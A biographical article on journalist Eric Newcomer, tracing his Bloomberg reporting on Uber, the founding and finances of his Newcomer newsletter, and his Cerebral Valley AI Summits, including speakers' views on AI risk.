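# Eric Newcomer: from Bloomberg technology reporter to founder of the Newcomer newsletter

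## What did Eric Newcomer report before he went independent?

Eric Newcomer is an American journalist who covers startups and their investors. Since 2023, he has mostly covered companies that build artificial intelligence. He publishes the newsletter Newcomer, which he founded in October 2020 after six years as a reporter at Bloomberg News. By September 2026, it had more than 106,000 subscribers, including readers of the free posts, according to Newcomer. He also hosts the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, an invitation-based conference for AI founders and investors, and a podcast, Newcomer Pod. Its episodes include *Aydin Senkut on How Robotics Could Reshape the Economy* and a September 2026 interview with Josh Elman, formerly of Apple's Siri team, about where AI startups can still beat OpenAI.

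Readers who follow AI companies mostly go to Newcomer for reporting on who funds these companies, on what terms, and who controls them. He learned to report on such questions at Bloomberg, largely by covering Uber in the years when the ride-hailing company was private, losing money quickly and hiding a good deal from its regulators.

A startup is a young private company built to grow fast, usually with investors' money. It may lose money for years, on the theory that a large share of a new market will be worth more later than a profit now. Much of the funding comes from venture capital firms, which raise money from wealthy people and from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, then buy stakes in many startups. Most of those stakes return little, so the firms make their money on the few companies that sell for a high price or list on a stock exchange.

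A company with shares on an American exchange generally has to publish its results every quarter and have its accounts audited every year. A private company usually shows those numbers only to its directors, investors and lenders, who tend to promise confidentiality. Its valuation circulates more freely. This is the price per share in the latest investment round multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what one group of investors hoped for, and a company with a huge valuation can be losing huge sums. A reporter who wants the revenue or the losses has to find someone who has seen them and is willing to break a confidence. That person may have a motive, such as raising the value of a stake or forcing out a chief executive. Readers can seldom check the reported number until the company goes public, so confirmation by a second newsroom with its own source matters a good deal.

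### Education and first jobs

Newcomer grew up in Macon, Georgia, and graduated from Harvard in 2012 with a degree in philosophy, as he recounts on his company's page. He had edited his high school newspaper, and at Harvard he became associate managing editor of the student daily, *The Harvard Crimson*. He won awards there for a four-part investigation of sexual assault at the university, according to *Newcomer switches to tech and politics beat at Bloomberg* (Roush, 2019). He interned at the *Macon Telegraph*, the *Sun Sentinel* and the *Tampa Bay Times*. In the summer of 2012 he held a reporting fellowship at *The New York Times*. He wrote there about Bill de Blasio, later the mayor of New York, and about a lockout at a power company, and he chased a loose peacock through Queens.

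Newcomer expected to make a career in political reporting. His first full-time job was at the *Washington Examiner*, where he covered the District of Columbia's city hall, including the mayor's budget, council races and corruption scandals. The *Examiner* was then a free newspaper for subway commuters. According to Owens in *How Eric Newcomer scaled his startups newsletter into a $2 million business*, it lost its purpose once the transit authority extended phone signals underground and riders had something else to look at. The paper laid off much of its staff, including Newcomer.

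In 2013 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* offered Newcomer a job that was a clear step up. At about the same time, Harvard connections put him in touch with Jessica Lessin, a technology reporter who had left *The Wall Street Journal* to start a publication with her own money. Newcomer had no experience covering technology, but Lessin wanted, in his phrase, a "hungry young reporter." Local newspapers were already shrinking, which made the *Inquirer* job look less secure, and he turned it down. He moved to California in mid-2013 as Lessin's first employee.

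### The Information

Lessin named her publication The Information. It had a hard paywall, so only subscribers could read any of its articles, and a subscription cost about $400 a year. This was an odd choice at the time, because most technology news was free and funded by advertising, which earns a site more money the more visits it gets. The Information published a handful of articles a day, while TechCrunch and VentureBeat published dozens. Few people will pay $400 for news they can find elsewhere for free, so Lessin's reporters had to find stories that nobody else had, preferably ones that readers could use at work.

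Lessin told Owens in 2021 that a big story brought in subscribers directly, and that growth then stayed high for weeks as people found the publication in other ways. Newcomer found the standard hard to meet. He was new to the subject, the staff was tiny, and he had to cover the whole industry while producing original features. He described it to Owens as "a trial by fire." He says the experience taught him as much about business as about reporting. He concluded that journalism could be very lucrative if it focused on an affluent audience, and he credits Lessin with seeing this early, when many people in the news business were pessimistic about its future.

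His main scoop there was that Amazon planned to buy Twitch, a site where people broadcast themselves playing video games. He put the price at $1.1 billion in a biography from his Bloomberg years, MITCNC's *Eric Newcomer*, where he also listed two pieces he considered ahead of their time. In one, he questioned whether "sharing economy" companies, whose apps connect customers with people offering rides or rooms, could go on treating their workers as independent contractors. In the other, written before a backlash in India against Facebook's Internet.org project, he questioned how benevolent the project was. The contractor question turned out to be good preparation for covering Uber.

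### Uber's losses

Bloomberg advertised for a reporter on startups in 2014, and Newcomer applied. The narrower beat suited him because he could get to know investors and founders instead of jumping between subjects. His new employer also sold expensive information to people who needed it for work. Bloomberg's newsroom supports the Bloomberg Terminal, a data service for financial firms that costs about $23,000 a year, and Newcomer has called the arrangement "a tax on the entire financial system." In the biography, he said he kept in regular contact with investors and chief executives and often relied on anonymous sources, whom he did not reveal.

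Uber, founded in 2009 and run from San Francisco by its co-founder Travis Kalanick, had expanded around the world on venture money and was valued at $69 billion by early 2017. On August 25, 2016, Newcomer reported that the company had lost at least $1.27 billion in the first six months of that year. Business Insider's *Uber lost a whopping $1.27 billion in the first half of 2016* credited the story to him and said that Uber's head of finance, Gautam Gupta, had gone through the numbers with investors on a conference call the previous Friday. Uber had lost about $520 million in the first quarter and more than $750 million in the second. The first-quarter figure left out interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (the gradual writing-off of things the company had already bought), so the full loss would ordinarily have been larger.

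Newcomer cited anonymous "people familiar with the matter," and Uber had published nothing that readers could check their figures against. The New York Times' *How Uber Lost More Than $1 Billion* (2016) cited a person briefed on Uber's finances who gave nearly the same numbers: a loss of roughly $1.2 billion for the half year, around $750 million of it in the second quarter. An Uber spokesman declined to comment, and the *Times* acknowledged that Bloomberg had reported the loss first. Both sources may have been relying on what Gupta told investors. If so, the match confirms what Uber said privately, not how good its bookkeeping was, but that is still strong confirmation for a private company.

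Bloomberg had reported earlier that Uber was, by some measures, profitable in the United States in the first quarter, so people could attribute its losses to expansion abroad. The new story showed that Uber was no longer profitable there in the second quarter. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor who had long doubted Uber's valuation, told Bloomberg that few technology companies could lose so much so quickly, and that no private business had ever raised as much capital. NYU Stern's *Professor Aswath Damodaran is interviewed about Uber's $1.2 billion loss* (2016) records his remarks.

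### The Kalanick video

Newcomer's most widely seen story was based on video from a driver's dashboard camera. Bloomberg published it on February 28, 2017, and Free Malaysia Today's *Caught on video* (2017) reprinted most of the text. The video shows Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, riding with two friends in the back of an Uber Black, the company's high-end service. When one of them mentions that Uber is having a hard year, he answers that he makes sure every year is hard. After the friends get out, the driver, Fawzi Kamel, who had worked for Uber since 2011, complains to Kalanick that the company keeps raising its standards while dropping its prices. Kalanick replies that competitors forced Uber to offer cheaper rides and that it would otherwise have gone out of business. Kamel says that he has lost $97,000 and gone bankrupt because of Kalanick. Kalanick denies having cut fares on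 Black, swears, and then says the line that made the video famous: "Some people don't like to take responsibility for their own shit."

Kamel offered the recording himself. Newcomer writes in *The Fictionalized Viral Uber Driver* that the driver emailed him on February 22 under the subject line "About uber," called Kalanick arrogant and said he wanted the video to go viral. Newcomer replied thirteen minutes later, "Send me the video!" Kamel sent it on condition that Newcomer publish nothing without his permission, which took a couple of days to get, partly because Kamel was still driving for Uber and hard to reach. Bloomberg could not pay him, though he had spent $60 of his own money to recover the footage. He later told Newcomer that no other reporter had replied to him.

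Kamel wrote in his email that the ride was "last Sunday," but the published story dated it to Super Bowl Sunday, more than two weeks before he wrote. The date doesn't affect the argument, and the recording made the exchange itself hard to dispute. Newcomer also examined whether Kamel or Kalanick was right about the fares, which the recording could not settle. He sided with Kamel, reporting that people driving for Uber Black earned less than before and faced far more competition from the company's cheaper services. The Week's *Uber CEO caught on camera yelling at his Uber driver* highlighted that passage.

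Kalanick apologized to his staff the same day. In the message, which KCUR (2017) quoted, he wrote that he must "fundamentally change as a leader and grow up." He added that this was the first time he had admitted he needed help with leadership, and that he intended to get it. Kalanick eventually met with Kamel and paid him $200,000, some of which went toward Kamel's debts.

### The concealed data breach

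The next major Uber story came on November 21, 2017, when Kalanick was no longer chief executive. Newcomer's *Uber Paid Hackers to Delete Stolen Data on 57 Million People* (2017) reported that hackers had stolen personal data from Uber in October 2016 and that the company had kept the theft secret for more than a year. Newcomer has the only byline on the original, but the fuller text that TechCentral republished also credits Erik Larson with assistance. WBEZ's *Uber Data On 57 Million People Stolen In Massive Hack* (2017) confirms that Bloomberg had the story first.

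The 57 million people included about 50 million riders and 7 million drivers. The thieves took names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with the driver's license numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. Uber said they took no Social Security numbers, credit card details or trip locations. Later summaries have sometimes misstated these figures, for example by counting all 57 million people as customers.

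Two attackers got into a private section used by Uber's engineers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They found login credentials there and used them to steal an archive of rider and driver information from an Amazon cloud account. They then emailed Uber to ask for money, and the company paid them $100,000 to delete the data and stay quiet. Within days, according to Business Insider's *Here's how Uber reportedly tried to keep the lid on*, *The New York Times* reported that Uber had also made the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements and disguised the payment as a "bug bounty," a reward companies offer to researchers who report security flaws.

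The concealment was much worse because, when the hackers got in touch, Uber was negotiating with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, over its handling of customers' data. Uber agreed to a settlement in 2017 without mentioning the new breach. It had also paid New York's attorney general a $20,000 fine in January 2016 for being slow to disclose an earlier breach.

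Unlike the story on Uber's losses, this one drew most of its facts from Uber, which gave Bloomberg the numbers, the method of attack and an emailed statement from its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. An outside law firm had found the breach while investigating the security team for Uber's board, an inquiry Bloomberg had reported on the month before. The account was reliable on the central point because Uber was admitting the breach itself. But the new management had good reason to blame the old one, and outsiders could test little of the evidence for Uber's belief that nobody had misused the data.

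Khosrowshahi asked Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, to resign and fired Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan. New York's attorney general opened an investigation, and a customer sued for negligence. A deputy information commissioner in Britain warned that the concealment would mean higher fines, HeraldNet reported. Uber told the FTC and the attorney general about the breach on the day the story appeared, so the legal consequences followed from the company's disclosure as well as from Newcomer's article.

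The consequences for Sullivan lasted almost nine years. A federal jury convicted him of obstruction of justice and one other charge over the cover-up, and in 2023 a judge gave him three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) dates that judgment to May 9. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to find a connection, or "nexus," between his conduct and the FTC proceeding, and that withholding information could be obstruction only if he had a duty to disclose it. The Ninth Circuit rejected his appeal on March 13, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025). It refused a rehearing that November, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner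 v. United States* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the Court declined to take the case on June 29, 2026, ending his direct appeal.

### Did the video bring Kalanick down?

In January 2018, Newcomer and his Bloomberg colleague Brad Stone revisited the whole crisis in *Bloomberg Businessweek*. *The Fall of Travis Kalanick Was a Lot Weirder and Darker* (Newcomer and Stone, 2018) describes what happened in Uber's boardroom during the months of bad press before Kalanick left. Owens calls it the definitive account. For Newcomer, it was a change from breaking news to a long reconstruction of events whose outline readers already knew.

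He was also writing about events in which his own work had played some part, though how large a part is debatable. The Wikipedia article *Eric Newcomer* says the video story contributed to Kalanick's resignation in June 2017, and that claim has some merit. The video led Kalanick to admit that he needed help to lead, which no earlier scandal had done. Newcomer's text had raised the possibility that investors might doubt Kalanick's fitness to run a company of that size, and investors later forced him out.

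But the complaint they made in June was that Kalanick had exposed Uber to legal risk, and his rudeness to a driver created very little. Uber's serious legal trouble came from other conduct. By November 2017, American authorities had opened at least five criminal probes into matters that included possible bribes, illicit software and the theft of a competitor's intellectual property. Nine days before the video appeared, the former Uber engineer Susan Fowler had also published an account of sexual harassment at the company. In an interview carried by NPR Illinois (2019), Mike Isaac, who covered Uber for *The New York Times* and wrote a book about it, traced the harassment problem to a culture of winning "at all costs". He said Uber had put growth far ahead of building a working human resources system, and that in 2017 one scandal after another kept breaking.

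The dates also suggest that the video was not the main reason Kalanick lost his job. Bloomberg's own story described Uber as having been through "a bad year compressed down into an awful three months" before the video was public, and Kalanick stayed in his job for almost four months afterward. The hidden breach cannot have been part of the public case against him, because it was not revealed until November, although Uber says he had known about it for a year by then. The evidence therefore supports little more than the claim that the video contributed to his removal. It gave the public a short, memorable picture of his temper when investors already had weightier reasons to want him gone, and he would probably have lost his job without it. Kamel came to think that removing him had been a big mistake.

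### The technology and politics beat

Newcomer kept covering Uber through its stock market debut in May 2019, when it raised $8.1 billion. The company then had to publish its results every quarter, which made the kind of leak that had made his name in 2016 much less newsworthy. In December 2019, he and Lizette Chapman covered Uber's disclosure of 3,000 sexual assault claims from the previous year.

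Roush reported in October 2019 that Newcomer was moving to a beat covering technology and politics, which brought him partway back to the career he had once planned. Fortune's *Eric Newcomer* lists the stories the magazine carried under his name. In February 2020 he wrote about a fundraiser that Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, was hosting for President Trump. In March he reported that Uber and Airbnb were lobbying Congress to rescue the gig workers who supplied their services and rarely received benefits. This was close to the contractor question he had covered at The Information. In May he co-wrote a story about an executive order that Trump was expected to sign against social media platforms. He also continued to cover Uber, including its $2.65 billion purchase of Postmates, a delivery company, in July. Three months later, tired of editors who wanted less opinion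 in his copy, he left Bloomberg to start the newsletter.

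## How did he turn a newsletter into a company?

Newcomer quarreled with his Bloomberg editors over a technology newsletter he wrote there. They wanted "analysis," which he told Owens meant "just safe opinions that you can get away with in the Bloomberg world." He admired Ben Smith, whose media column in *The New York Times* mixed scoops with argument in a recognizable voice. In Sar's *A chat with Eric Newcomer, the indie scoop machine*, from July 2022, he said that news reporters slip their views into supposedly neutral stories anyway, through framing, tone and choice of quotations, and that he preferred to state his openly.

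He had also spent years writing about people who start companies, and he wanted to start his own. Two friends, Max Child and James Wilsterman, who run the voice-game company Volley, pushed him to do it. When he phoned the technology writer Casey Newton to say he was planning a newsletter on Substack, Newton replied that he was about to announce one himself. Newcomer quit about a month later. He had only about 19,000 Twitter followers, but he trusted his sources to keep giving him stories that would attract readers.

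Substack made this cheap to try. It gives a writer a website, a mailing list and a way to charge for subscriptions, and takes 10% of what readers pay. Fees from Stripe, which processes the card payments, bring the total to about 13%. Writers deal with Stripe directly, so they can leave Substack without losing their paying customers, and Newcomer thought this helped Substack recruit them. Substack also paid some writers large advances to join. It offered Newcomer a "tiny" one, according to Axios' *Substack writer Eric Newcomer says his revenue surpassed $1M in 2023* (2024), and he didn't take it.

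In the launch announcement, *Welcome to Newcomer!*, he promised to write "for the industry," meaning founders, their employees, their investors and "the people who think they should be fired." Talking Biz News, a trade site, quoted the line when it reported his departure. He said he would assume readers knew how venture capital worked, publish investment information that firms preferred to keep private, and say what he thought. He defended using anonymous sources, arguing that nondisclosure agreements and the fear of offending business partners make people much blander on the record than in private. He also thought coverage of Silicon Valley had become so negative that a contrarian could now be somewhat optimistic. That position also made commercial sense, because his sources, subjects and likely customers were largely the same people.

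His company's recruiting page, *Freelance for Newcomer Tech Reporting and Data Journalism*, dates his resignation to October 2021. That must be a mistake, since he already had 1,000 paying subscribers by February of that year.

### The Andreessen Horowitz story

Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber and Tony Xu of the delivery company DoorDash gave Newcomer interviews early on. But Owens credits a January 2021 story with establishing the newsletter's reputation in Silicon Valley. It described how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had courted the press for years and then dropped it.

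Newcomer's *The Unauthorized Story of Andreessen Horowitz* centers on Margit Wennmachers, who joined the firm in 2010, a year after it opened, and handled its press relations. She sought magazine covers for its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and encouraged Andreessen to write his well-known 2011 essay on how software was "eating the world." She also held dinners at her San Francisco home where reporters met the firm's partners and the founders they had backed. Newcomer went to one in 2014 and felt he had finally been let inside. A rival publicist told him that the firm cut off information to anyone who crossed it.

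Coverage of Andreessen Horowitz was admiring until about 2015, when reporters, including Newcomer, began to examine the failings of Zenefits, a human resources software company in which the firm had invested heavily. In September 2016 Rolfe Winkler reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the firm's returns trailed those of its rivals Benchmark and Sequoia. By 2021, Newcomer wrote, the firm had mostly stopped talking to journalists, even anonymously. About a tenth of its 200 staff worked in marketing, and it was expanding an editorial operation that already produced popular podcasts.

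Much of Newcomer's portrait of Wennmachers came from people he did not name, so readers largely had to trust him. She talked to him for more than an hour on condition that he not quote her, and asked him to write that she strenuously disagreed with many of his characterizations and facts. He did, but readers never learned which ones. His account of the firm's strategy was easier to check, because Andreessen Horowitz announced its own publication later that month. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, carried the text of the announcement along with a complaint from the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler that the industry needed more independent views and less sycophancy.

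Other journalists took the story seriously. Fortune's *Tech and crypto funder Andreessen Horowitz wants to replace the media* (2021) called it excellent, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Andreessen Horowitz's new media entity is an op-ed page* repeated his finding about the firm's silence. Axios' *The new media mogul* (2021) listed Substack among the firm's investments, a connection Newcomer had disclosed in the story.

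When the new publication, Future, appeared in June 2021, he decided that the backlash he had helped start was overblown. Future printed essays and broke no news, he wrote in *Andreessen Horowitz and the Future*, so it wasn't competing with reporters. He was more worried about the firm's refusal to answer questions. Political reporters can file records requests and hear from rival parties, but companies face no such pressure to explain themselves. If employees who like their bosses won't talk, even a fair-minded reporter will hear mainly from angry ones willing to break their nondisclosure agreements, and will come away with a negative story.

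Newcomer kept writing about Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2022 he and Mathews profiled the firm in *Andreessen Horowitz Conquered Venture Capital Without Breaking a Sweat*, published jointly with *Fortune*. He had written in the 2021 story that Winkler's report was probably right, but that he couldn't be sure unless someone leaked him the firm's returns. The newsletter published those returns in 2025.

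### What readers pay for

Stories like that take weeks or months, so Newcomer filled the gaps with interviews, short commentary and charts of funding trends that readers could share on social media. In his first year he also ran a series on who owned how much of companies such as DoorDash and GitLab. He investigated Palantir, the data-analysis company, which was investing in businesses about to go public while negotiating lucrative contracts with them. Leaked documents make the newsletter grow fastest, according to the notes for Podrocket's *Eric Newcomer on Scaling to 80,000 Newsletter Subs, How to Pitch Reporters* (2024). On his subscription page, Newcomer advertises "secret fundraising documents" and a quarterly anonymous survey of venture capitalists.

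He puts some of his scoops in odd places. In a footnote to his essay on Future, he reported that Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to invest in Sourcegraph, a code search company, at a valuation of about $2.6 billion, roughly 250 times its annual revenue. He told Owens that readers enjoy not knowing what they will get.

Everything was free at first, and he called an early subscription "an act of goodwill." He put up a paywall in January 2021, and the number of paying readers climbed sharply. The Andreessen Horowitz story came out the same month, so it is hard to say how many people subscribed because of the story and how many because of the paywall.

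He has never had much of a system for placing the paywall. Owens looked at several articles from late 2024 and found that readers could often read most of the reporting for free. One 600-word piece on venture firms' preference for young companies had a paywall only at the end, with no explanation of what was behind it. A scoop about investors raising a fund for space companies was cut off after a few sentences. Newcomer thinks people subscribe when he has a story nobody else has. A subscription cost $150 a year at launch and later $200. By October 2026, it cost $225 a year or $24.99 a month.

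### Subscribers and revenue

Nearly all the figures for the business come from Newcomer himself, and outsiders can't check them, but he publishes them more freely than most of the companies he covers do. He said in *Looking Back on Newcomer's First Year* that this was only fair, since he would publish other people's numbers if he got them. *Reflections on Newcomer Four Years In* and *A Newcomer Baby & Reflections on Newcomer's Five Year Anniversary* give later figures.

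| Date | Paid subscribers | Free subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,000 | | Owens |
| October 2021 | 1,374 | about 10,500 | Newcomer |
| July 2022 | over 1,900 | | Sar |
| January 2024 | over 2,000 | over 75,000 | Axios |
| October 2024 | over 2,500 | over 100,000 | Owens; Newcomer |
| October 2025 | over 2,700 | over 100,000 | Newcomer |

He gained his first 1,000 paying readers in about four months and the next 1,700 in more than four and a half years. The free list grew much faster, helped by a Substack feature that lets writers recommend each other's newsletters. In *My Bet on Substack*, from March 2023, he credited the feature with speeding up his growth to 50,000 signups. Readers who come through recommendations seem less inclined to pay, since paid subscribers fell from about 12% of the list in 2021 to less than 3% in 2025. He wrote in October 2024 that the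 paid count had been "relatively flat" for two years, although the rounded figures he gave suggest some growth.

In 2022 the business brought in about $310,000 in revenue, most of it presumably from subscriptions, since 1,900 readers at $150 would have paid $285,000 before fees. In 2023 it brought in $1.6 million and earned $712,000 in net income, though the number of paying readers barely changed. The main difference was the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, which began that March, and its sponsors.

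In October 2024, Newcomer expected more than $2 million in revenue and more than $1 million in profit for the year, based on contracts that sponsors and others had already committed to. A year later, he forecast more than $3 million in revenue and about $1 million in profit for 2025. He had hoped for $4 million in revenue. Both forecasts came late in the year, so they are probably close to the actual results. The profit margin fell from roughly half to a third, which he attributed to the cost of developing new events.

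Subscriptions could have supplied at most a quarter of the $2 million in revenue. If all 2,500 paid subscribers in October 2024 had paid the full $200, they would have brought in $500,000, and Newcomer would have kept $435,000 after Substack and Stripe took 13%. Any discounts would have lowered both amounts. He told Owens that events supplied at least 75% of revenue. Sponsors often buy packages that cover the summit, the newsletter and the podcast, which makes event income hard to separate from advertising, but together sponsors and events bring in most of the revenue.

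Newcomer has sold six podcast ads for around $100,000, as much as 500 subscribers pay in a year at $200 each. He could charge that because so many founders and investors read him, and he limited each newsletter or podcast episode to one sponsor. Subscriptions still provide steady income between events, which he calls a "safety net," and they paid for his first hires. He owns the company outright and has never raised outside money.

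### The staff and the podcasts

Newcomer's first employee, Riley Konsella, joined in 2022 as chief of staff to help increase subscriptions. Newcomer soon realized that sponsorship offered more room to grow, and Konsella now runs the business side. Madeline Renbarger came from *Business Insider* in January 2024 as the first reporter other than Newcomer. Jonathan Weber, who had worked with Newcomer at The Information and later edited *The San Francisco Standard*, began editing part-time that year and is now editor at large. Newcomer's mother has proofread the newsletter since the beginning.

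Tom Dotan left *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 and now covers the business of AI as senior correspondent. He and Newcomer had already hosted the podcast *Dead Cat* with Katie Benner of *The New York Times*. In a September 2021 episode, the three argued about whether the press had overplayed the story of Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing startup. Newcomer told Sar that the podcast suited the "weird, insider, meta debates" that didn't belong in the newsletter. The Newcomer Podcast followed, and in 2024 Newcomer brought in Christopher Gates, the founding executive producer of TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast, to help relaunch it.

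By October 2026 the company had four full-time employees and several other contributors, including Cain Hillier, its first reporter in Europe. Newcomer had originally promised readers his own opinions, but now other people also write under his surname. In his five-year post, he said he tries to take responsibility for everything the newsletter publishes, even when he hasn't edited it, and admitted he was still working out how to handle this.

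### A stake in Substack

As a reporter, Newcomer had avoided investing in startups so that readers could trust his judgment of them. He made an exception in March 2023, when Substack offered shares to its writers and he invested $5,000. Axios' *Substack invites newsletter writers to invest* (2023) reported that more than 17,000 writers were earning money on the platform, and that the top ten together made over $25 million a year.

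The price valued Substack at $585 million, the same as in its 2021 funding round before counting the new money. Since then, startup valuations had collapsed, as Newcomer himself had reported, and Substack had abandoned an attempt to raise money and laid off 14% of its staff. He wanted to support a company that had made his job possible, and he didn't present the purchase as a bargain. He said he was "already compromised" because his income ran through Substack's platform. He repeated the disclosure when he interviewed the founders that May in *Inside Substack*. He later also made small investments in Volley and two friends' startups.

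The stake doesn't seem to have softened his views on Substack's content moderation. He had told Sar in 2022 that he wouldn't want to run a company that made it so easy for anti-vaccine writers to earn money. In January 2024 he told Axios that Substack shouldn't let pro-Nazi writers earn money there.

Substack's growth has since slowed, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Morris and Nir (2026) discuss in *The future of media belongs to the Sickos*. They dispute that newsletters have peaked, and say their two publications have just had their best quarters. A slowdown would hurt Newcomer less than it would hurt most writers on the platform, because so much of his money comes from events.

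In 2024, Newcomer told Owens that creators and journalists were on a "collision course." He said creators were busy building businesses, while many journalists didn't want to learn how theirs made money. He expected institutions like *The New York Times* to survive and much of the rest of the media to end up in a "messy middle" of creators and independent reporters. A year later, as advertisers were starting to spend on influencers, he worried that people would group his company with traditional media.

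## How did AI become the centre of his reporting and events?

Newcomer had doubted most of the booms he covered. He wrote in *Introducing the Cerebral Valley AI Summit*, the 2023 post announcing his first conference, that self-driving cars and crypto "felt absurd," and that on-demand services such as Uber had disrupted less than people predicted. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and other material on request, was the first Silicon Valley hype cycle he had "really believed in." Its makers were showing results as they went along, and its products, unlike driverless cars, could be useful without being perfect. He decided to hold an industry event "while deals are getting done and excitement is red hot."

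### The first summit

The plan grew out of a trip to San Francisco for his bachelor party. Newcomer told Owens he wanted to write the trip off as a business expense. His friends Max Child and James Wilsterman of Volley had a big office in Hayes Valley, a neighborhood nicknamed "Cerebral Valley" for its AI startups. The office was free on Thursdays, when their staff worked from home. Newcomer texted some people, and within 40 minutes he had a partner at Benchmark, a partner at Kleiner Perkins and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI. The event took six weeks to plan.

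About 200 people came to the summit on March 30, 2023. The speakers included Ali Ghodsi of the data company Databricks, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, and David Luan of Adept, who had been an early OpenAI employee. In *What We Learned at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit*, Newcomer thanked more than a dozen sponsors, including Samsung Next, Oracle, Nvidia and the venture firm Greylock. The summit made money almost immediately, but it was cramped and had no separate space for people to talk business. Newcomer spent part of the day "shushing some very rich people," as he recalled in *Cerebral Valley AI Summit 2* (2023).

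The second summit, on November 15, 2023, moved to the SFJAZZ Center and drew more than 300 people. Newcomer and Volley have since run two summits a year, one in San Francisco each November and one elsewhere, starting with New York in June 2024. In 2025 his company added Breaking the Bank, on AI in finance and commerce, and Deus Ex Medicina, on AI in health, according to Newcomer's *We're Back. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit Will Bring Together Leaders*. The Machine Earning AI Summit, on commerce, and a summit on voice AI followed in 2026.

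### Who gets in, who pays and who asks the questions

People have to apply to attend, and Newcomer turns many away. He wants startup founders first and investors second, because he sells the summit as a place to make deals. Ticket prices have come to reflect those priorities. Everyone paid $599 for the first summit, but founders have since received a discount because sponsors want to meet them. Newcomer's *Announcing Cerebral Valley 2* listed tickets at $1,599, or $299 for founders. By late 2024, Owens reported, venture capitalists were paying $1,600 and founders $150. For November 2026, the standard ticket cost $1,299 and the founder ticket $199, while people in professional services and business development, who mostly come to find clients, paid $2,999.

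The summit transformed his business more through sponsorship than through ticket sales. If all roughly 500 people at the two 2023 summits had paid full price, tickets would have brought in about $600,000, but the founders at the second one paid much less. Subscriptions probably added $300,000 to $400,000. His company's revenue that year was $1.6 million, so sponsors must have supplied at least $600,000 of it. The top sponsors get their names on the stage backdrop and in the videos. Venture firms have also co-hosted the VIP dinners, first Greylock and then Kleiner Perkins.

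Most sessions are on-stage interviews, and many are later posted free on YouTube. Owens describes the interviewers as journalists, which is mostly right. Newcomer did six of the 13 interviews listed in the November 2023 Cerebral Valley Summit program. Technology journalists Casey Newton, Ellen Huet and Alex Konrad did one each, and Volley's founders did the other four. Wilsterman, whose company makes voice games, interviewed the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa devices, which is closer to a conversation between business contacts than to journalism.

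### Did the MosaicML deal start there?

The summit is known as a place for deals largely because of Databricks' acquisition of MosaicML. MosaicML was a two-year-old startup with 62 employees that helped companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on their own data. Databricks agreed to buy it for $1.3 billion in June 2023. Business Insider's *Eric Newcomer is bringing his Cerebral Valley AI Summit to New York* (2024) reported that the two companies had negotiated the purchase over dinner at the summit.

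Beltran (2023), in *Databricks wasn't looking to buy, and MosaicML wasn't selling*, reconstructed the deal from interviews with both chief executives. Databricks's Ghodsi and MosaicML's Naveen Rao had long known of each other but first met on March 30. At the speakers' dinner that night, they talked about how customers buy cloud services and what worries them about security. They exchanged numbers and agreed to do more together, but Databricks wasn't looking for an acquisition and Rao didn't want to sell.

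Ghodsi spent the next few weeks reading about MosaicML. In April, Replit, a coding company and big Databricks customer, announced that it was using both companies' software to train its models. In Newcomer Pod's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak* (2023), Ghodsi told Newcomer on stage that November that he had also found one of his key employees studying MosaicML's website and admiring its prices. In early May his head of acquisitions told him to bid that weekend or risk losing the company. (Beltran dates the conversation to Friday, May 7, but May 7 was a Sunday in 2023.) Ghodsi planned to open at $500 million and stop at $800 million. After three weeks of bargaining, he signed a deal for $1.3 billion.

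The two men therefore met at the summit and negotiated more than a month later. They might well have met anyway, since they shared customers and other companies were already trying to buy MosaicML. But Rao had turned those buyers down, partly because he disliked big-company politics, and a friendly evening with Ghodsi may have made Databricks seem different. Databricks paid in its own stock, which didn't trade on any exchange, so the $1.3 billion price depended on what people thought Databricks was worth.

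Newcomer has used the story to promote his summits. "I did not get a fee!" he wrote when he announced the second one, where Ghodsi and Rao spoke first. In *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak* (2026), he wrote that Ghodsi "famously bought a unicorn startup out of our first event." A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion, and MosaicML reached that value only through the price Databricks paid. During the talks, Rao was still arguing that investors would value it that highly if he asked them. Newcomer also wrote that people had raised rounds of $100 million or more through connections made at his summits, but he didn't name them, so outsiders can't check those successes as they can the MosaicML deal.

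### From the pause letter to agents

AI safety was on the agenda from the start. Shortly before the first summit, Mostaque signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He said on stage that more advanced models could be an "existential threat" to society and that some of the companies building them were "completely opaque." Ghodsi thought it was too late to pause and said other countries would carry on. He said AI would make everyone far more productive, including criminals, and that the remedy was to build AI that could counter them.

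One of the 15 sessions at the November 2023 summit was devoted to the subject. Newton interviewed Holden Karnofsky, then director of AI strategy at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, for 20 minutes. Karnofsky wanted firm red lines that would require a company to stop work if its models became more capable than it could contain. In his write-up, Newcomer called Karnofsky the strongest voice for caution at the event and noted that he was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

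Few of the investors on stage shared Karnofsky's alarm. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, wasn't particularly worried about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Vinod Khosla didn't expect AI to end society either, but he opposed doing important research in the open because China could use it. Mustafa Suleyman was more worried than Hoffman, with whom he had started the chatbot company Inflection. Rao said cost alone would rule out any existential danger for a long time, and that disinformation and robot safety deserved attention first.

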